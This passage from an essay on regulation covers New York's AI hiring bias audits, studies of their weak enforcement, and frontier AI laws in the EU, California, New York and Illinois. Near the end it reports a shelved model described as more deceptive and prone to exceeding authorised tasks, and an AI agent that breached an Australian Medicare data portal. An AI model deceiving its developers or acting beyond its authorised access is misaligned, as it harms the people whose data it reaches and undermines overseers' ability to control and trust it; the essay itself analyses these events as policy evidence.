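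Edelman's account of decline begins with vague law, but in Bamberger and Mulligan's study vague law went together with stronger internal offices. This is probably because the companies faced an active regulator and could not tell which paperwork would satisfy it. But Bamberger and Mulligan chose privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders, so their study shows what is possible rather than what is typical. Waldman's engineers may also have worked at companies with impressive privacy officers, since a senior officer can influence strategy while the people writing the code barely notice. Neither study measured whether users' data was any safer.

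### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is a test of the idea for AI. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check it every year for differences in its results by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit's results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

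In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain the main calculation with an example. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, dividing the women's selection rate (40%) by the men's (50%) gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

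The city's Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaching it, although other discrimination law would still apply. The hope was that applicants would avoid biased tools, and that fear of federal enforcement would push employers towards fairer ones. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules also do not settle how an auditor should get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

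In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audit results of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each (Wright and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). The search and follow-up emails turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

### Breaking the law, or outside it?

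Wright and colleagues do not interpret these figures as mass disobedience. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Whether an employer needs an audit for a given product therefore depends on how it uses the product. The law firm Fisher Phillips tells employers that they can properly treat themselves as outside the law if human managers play the predominant role.

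An employer with no published audit may be acting lawfully, because it uses no tool of the kind the law covers or gives the tool too little weight for the law to apply. It may also be breaking the law, by skipping the audit or by commissioning one and hiding the result. An outsider cannot tell which, and the study's term "null compliance" describes this gap in public knowledge. When the researchers contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said that the law did not apply to them, which nobody outside those companies could check.

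One employer in the study did report a clear change of conduct. It said that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs in order to comply. This partly answers Kaminski, since the duty led at least one company to decide against using the technology. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers stop and discuss whether they need such tools. But using fewer tools may not reduce discrimination, because human recruiters can be biased too and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

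There were also signs that employers published selectively. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports fell below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and some said they had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. Employers have a reason to withhold an audit, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a discrimination case built on the company's own published figures could cost much more.

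### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues later gathered all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. That is compatible with the earlier study's low count, because an audit contains many ratios and a single one below 0.8 places it in the 53%.

Missing data was a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed some applicants whose sex or race the employer did not know, and the calculations left those people out. Suppose that in the example above the tool also assessed 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would fall from 40% to 27% and their impact ratio from 0.8 to 0.53. If it advanced them, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation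 for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which they accept is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share was 28%.

Some audits had little connection with the employer's own hiring. The law lets employers pool data with others that use the same tool, so a published report may include few or none of the employer's applicants. It also allows invented test data when there are too few real records, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such an audit can meet the city's requirements without revealing anything about bias.

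A bias audit is much narrower than the impact assessments that the GDPR and Canada's directive require, so those assessments may not have the same faults. But researchers were able to find these faults because the audits were published. The GDPR does not require employers to publish their assessments, which makes a comparable study of European practice much harder.

### An agency that waited for complaints

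The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller's office examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". State auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

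All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison shows how closely the department read the audits it had. It doesn't show how many other employers should have published an audit.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Their employer sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account is hardly flattering to the industry. The shortage of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because most test complaints were misdirected and applicants cannot tell whether the law covers the tool that rejected them. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

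This may change. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and more aggressive enforcement in general. If the department starts to enforce the law on hiring tools more actively, researchers can see whether employers behave differently under the same law.

### Results and paperwork

The state pollution laws and Local Law 144 both required companies to examine themselves, but not to reach a particular result. Manufacturers also had to report their toxic releases to the federal register, so outsiders could track those releases independently of the companies' plans. Under New York's law, the employer decides whether the law applies and hires the auditor, and outsiders usually see only the figures in the audit.

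The way auditors are chosen, paid and checked can affect what organisations do. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories usually chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. The reformed auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Because the factories were randomly chosen for the reform, this is stronger evidence of cause than any of the other studies here. But an honest report could get a factory in Gujarat into trouble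 because the state had legal limits on pollution, whereas Local Law 144 has no equivalent limit on bias.

Together, the studies favour duties that a company cannot easily avoid through its own choice of definitions, with results that outsiders can check and a regulator who acts on them. They do not show how much each of these features contributes, or whether a company would have acted without such duties. Years before New York required any audits, for example, Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm that favoured men.

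Coglianese and Lazer recommended management-based regulation for situations where results are hard to measure, which also makes it hard to find out whether the regulation has worked. Hiring is a partial exception, because an employer can count whom a tool selects. Wright and colleagues suggest that a better law could set a minimum impact ratio, though they admit that any figure would be arbitrary and blunt. New York has no minimum ratio and no central register of audits, and nobody has a full list of the employers that use these tools, so it is unknown whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination.

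## Can this kind of law govern the most capable AI systems?

Laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) mostly concern disasters that have not happened, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The effects of a hiring tool are easier to measure, because an employer can count whom it selects. The frontier laws still use much the same method as the AI Act's rules for hiring tools, and they largely let developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

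### Why legislators leave so much to developers

The AI Act's history shows how quickly a statute can go out of date. In *Adaptive Regulation*, Thibault Schrepel (2026) recounts that the first draft, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. A tool for medical diagnosis would have faced stricter rules than one for creative writing. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the model behind it could be used for either. The European Parliament responded by adding a chapter that sets duties for general-purpose models according to their capabilities rather than their purpose. Schrepel thinks this change was possible only because the Act was still a draft.

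A duty to find and reduce whatever risks a model poses is less likely to need such a repair than a numerical threshold, which becomes outdated sooner. As DLA Piper (2025) explains, the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, while California's law sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Both laws use computation as a proxy for capability, so a developer that learns to train models more efficiently could build an equally dangerous one below either threshold.

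Legislators also lack knowledge that developers have. Only a few companies build these models, and their staff test a model before anyone outside can use it. Even the staff cannot fully explain why it behaves as it does. Teubner's black-box argument seems to suit this situation, since it allows a regulator to learn from outward behaviour alone.

### Why that may be a mistake

But that kind of learning requires repeated interactions and mistakes that people can survive. California's law addresses single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A regulator cannot let several of these happen in order to improve the rules. It would have to learn from tests and near misses instead, and developers would have to disclose them.

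Developers' knowledge makes them useful to a regulator but also hard to contradict, and Teubner conceded that self-regulation cannot work under that kind of inequality. Developers also influence the law itself. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than a rival bill and might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. A company that helps draft a law can influence it from the start, whereas the employers in Edelman's account of legal endogeneity gained their influence gradually, through the courts.

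In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked the US Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. Its letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), also called for mandatory independent audits.

The arguments for and against are partly about different questions. Developers may know best how a model behaves, but that gives them no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept. A law could leave testing to developers while someone else sets the limit, or at least checks the results.

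### Europe: powers to intervene after release

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Their developers must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

Independent experts drafted a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to fill in the detail until harmonised standards are ready. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer writes a framework in which it defines its own risk tiers, based largely on what the model can do, and states in advance which risks it will accept. If a model's risk exceeds the accepted level,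 the developer may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

Signatories must show the Commission's AI Office their framework and a report on each model. They generally must also bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions, such as when the model is demonstrably as safe as one that has already gone through the process. The Commission can demand more information, test a model itself and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. It can therefore overrule a developer's view of what is acceptable, but a developer does not need its approval before releasing a model.

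### California, New York and Illinois: enforcing the developer's own plan

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a developer's own safety plan legally binding. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

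This gives legal force to promises that companies used to make voluntarily, but a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. Clifford Chance's *SB 53 California sets standards for AI transparency* (2025) notes that developers who make a material change to their frameworks must publish a justification within 30 days. A developer whose new model was about to cross a threshold could therefore raise the threshold and explain why. Outsiders could criticise the change, but no authority would have to approve it. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than its predecessor, SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed.

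The New York legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in 2025, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the amended act uses the same template as California's. The developer therefore again writes the framework. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The public can read the framework and the state can punish violations, but no outside body has to check beforehand that the company follows it.

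Illinois adds that check in SB 315, signed in July 2026, which follows the same template but also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028. The audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Cooley (2026) sees regulation moving from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work as intended. Developers must also send the state's emergency agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). These summaries matter because a model can be dangerous before its developer sells it.

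The audit improves on self-reporting, but it checks only compliance. An auditor could report that a company had ignored its own risk threshold, but would have less basis for objecting that the threshold was too high. The developer also hires the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there changed the system. The fines are small for companies of this size. Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act* lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The higher figure is 0.6% of the annual revenue at which the audit duty begins. Members of the public cannot sue under the Act.

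### Permission before release

Under the laws above, a developer releases a model when it is satisfied with its own assessment, and the authorities may object later. By contrast, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model. Schiff had explained his motive three months earlier in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), arguing that Congress had let technology companies regulate themselves over social media and that this had failed.

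A licence suits severe and irreversible harm because the government can act before the harm occurs. It also takes the final decision on release away from the company that profits from it. In Teubner's terms, a licence is closer to substantive law than the state laws are, because a public authority decides the outcome. Much of the work leading up to that decision would still be procedural.

Even with licensing, the problem of knowledge remains. Three federal bills, none of them law, would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would rely on independent verification organisations to evaluate models. The competing SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and let them test models before internal use and before release. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current federal bills, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.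 The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

An evaluator needs enough staff and equipment to test each model properly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal for mandatory evaluation before release by CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing and standards. Under that proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on whether CAISI could finish its evaluations on time. A licensing law without a deadline would avoid this weakness, but an understaffed agency could then delay safe models along with dangerous ones.

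### Voluntary checks in 2026

Developers are also setting up internal bodies without a statute requiring them to. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to form internal teams to monitor model safety and to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January. These are the sort of internal structures that Teubner wanted company law to create. But the pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A safety team without the power to delay a release would also fail the first of the three questions drawn from Teubner's theory.

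Someone at OpenAI evidently had that power in September. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

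This is good evidence that an internal check worked, since it stopped a valuable product, but much weaker evidence that any law did. SB 53 already required OpenAI to follow its own framework, and that may have played a part. But the company could also have worried about its reputation, or doubted that customers would want an agent that exceeded its instructions. OpenAI had also set the standards itself, so it could have chosen lower ones.

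Outside evaluators gained better access in the autumn. Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently, but within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

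These arrangements let outsiders see results that the state laws do not yet require developers to show them. They are a promising way to observe a black box, although readers of a redacted report have to trust that the company removed only what it needed to. But a company that gives access voluntarily can later reduce it. Illinois's auditors will be less exposed to that risk because the law will require developers to hire them.

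Internal checks also depend on staff who can raise concerns. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). One said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

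The public evidence does not settle whether OpenAI enforced ordinary confidentiality rules, as it says, or punished people on whom its internal checks depended, as the researchers' account implies. The case may also expose a gap in the law. SB 53 protects safety staff who report certain serious dangers or violations to the attorney general, federal authorities or people with the relevant responsibility inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR, although other employment law may protect some conversations with them.

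In the clearest failure, an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government learned of it only in September, as Information Age (2026) reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Either OpenAI discovered the breach late because its monitoring had failed, or it knew earlier and failed to warn the government.

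A shorter deadline might not have helped. The 72-hour rules in New York and Illinois apply to "critical safety incidents", a term that mainly covers death, injury and signs of catastrophic risk. The Illinois bill, for example, includes a requirement that an incident demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A breach with minor effects could fall outside these definitions, yet a regulator that can't wait for disasters to learn from needs to hear about near misses. The reports would also go to officials in Illinois or New York, not Canberra. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that such terms are hard to settle. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the United States still had no agreed definition of the incidents that companies must report.

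### Rules that change with the evidence

Schrepel proposes a different way to regulate fast-moving technology, which he calls adaptive regulation. Reflexive law is meant to change the regulated organisation, while the legal rule can stay the same for decades. In adaptive regulation, authorities gather evidence on how a rule works and revise the rule. The two are compatible, and Schrepel cites earlier work on reflexive law in support of rules that regulators can update separately. But his proposal is also close to Luhmann's view that law can only be reflexive about itself.

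In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, Schrepel (2025) examined eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024, including the AI Act, and found that most provide for collecting information without obliging anyone to act on it. Schrepel gives the example of Article 112 of the AI Act, which lists technological breakthroughs among the grounds for revising the Act but leaves the Commission free to decide whether to propose a revision. Under all eight laws, only the Commission can start the revision process.

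He would change this in four ways:

- Legislators would separate the essential parts of a law, such as protections for fundamental rights, from technical details that regulators can change quickly. For frontier AI, the details would include the computing thresholds.
- Regulators would receive data continuously, in a form that computers can process, instead of waiting for annual reports.
- Certain events, such as a set number of harmful incidents, would automatically require a review. National authorities could also demand one, so that a reluctant Commission could not block it.
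- Expert bodies would record what regulators had changed and why, and a separate board would look for conflicts between laws.

Some AI laws already provide for updates to their rules. The European Commission can adjust the AI Act's computing threshold without a new statute. In California, a state department must recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). The department cannot make the changes itself.

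Constant revision could make the law unpredictable, which Luhmann worried about when he discussed overload. Schrepel acknowledges the danger but argues that rules can change as long as people know how and when they will. He compares this to traffic lights in Amsterdam that adjust their timing when sensors detect waiting cyclists. The cyclists don't need to know about the sensors, because red and green still mean the same thing. The comparison is too favorable to his proposal, since a revised threshold can change what a developer has to do, perhaps halfway through building a model. Advance notice of the conditions for a change would reduce this disruption but not eliminate it.

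For frontier AI, the greater difficulty is that regulators depend on others for evidence. An automatic review after a certain number of incidents would work only if the authorities heard about the incidents, and in the Medicare case the affected government waited about three months. A review triggered by actual harm would also come too late to prevent a catastrophe. Regulators would need to base the trigger on warning signs, such as the results of dangerous-capability tests, which developers usually see first. They would still have to decide what level of risk justified a stricter rule. Schrepel accepts that such value judgements are political and fall outside his method.
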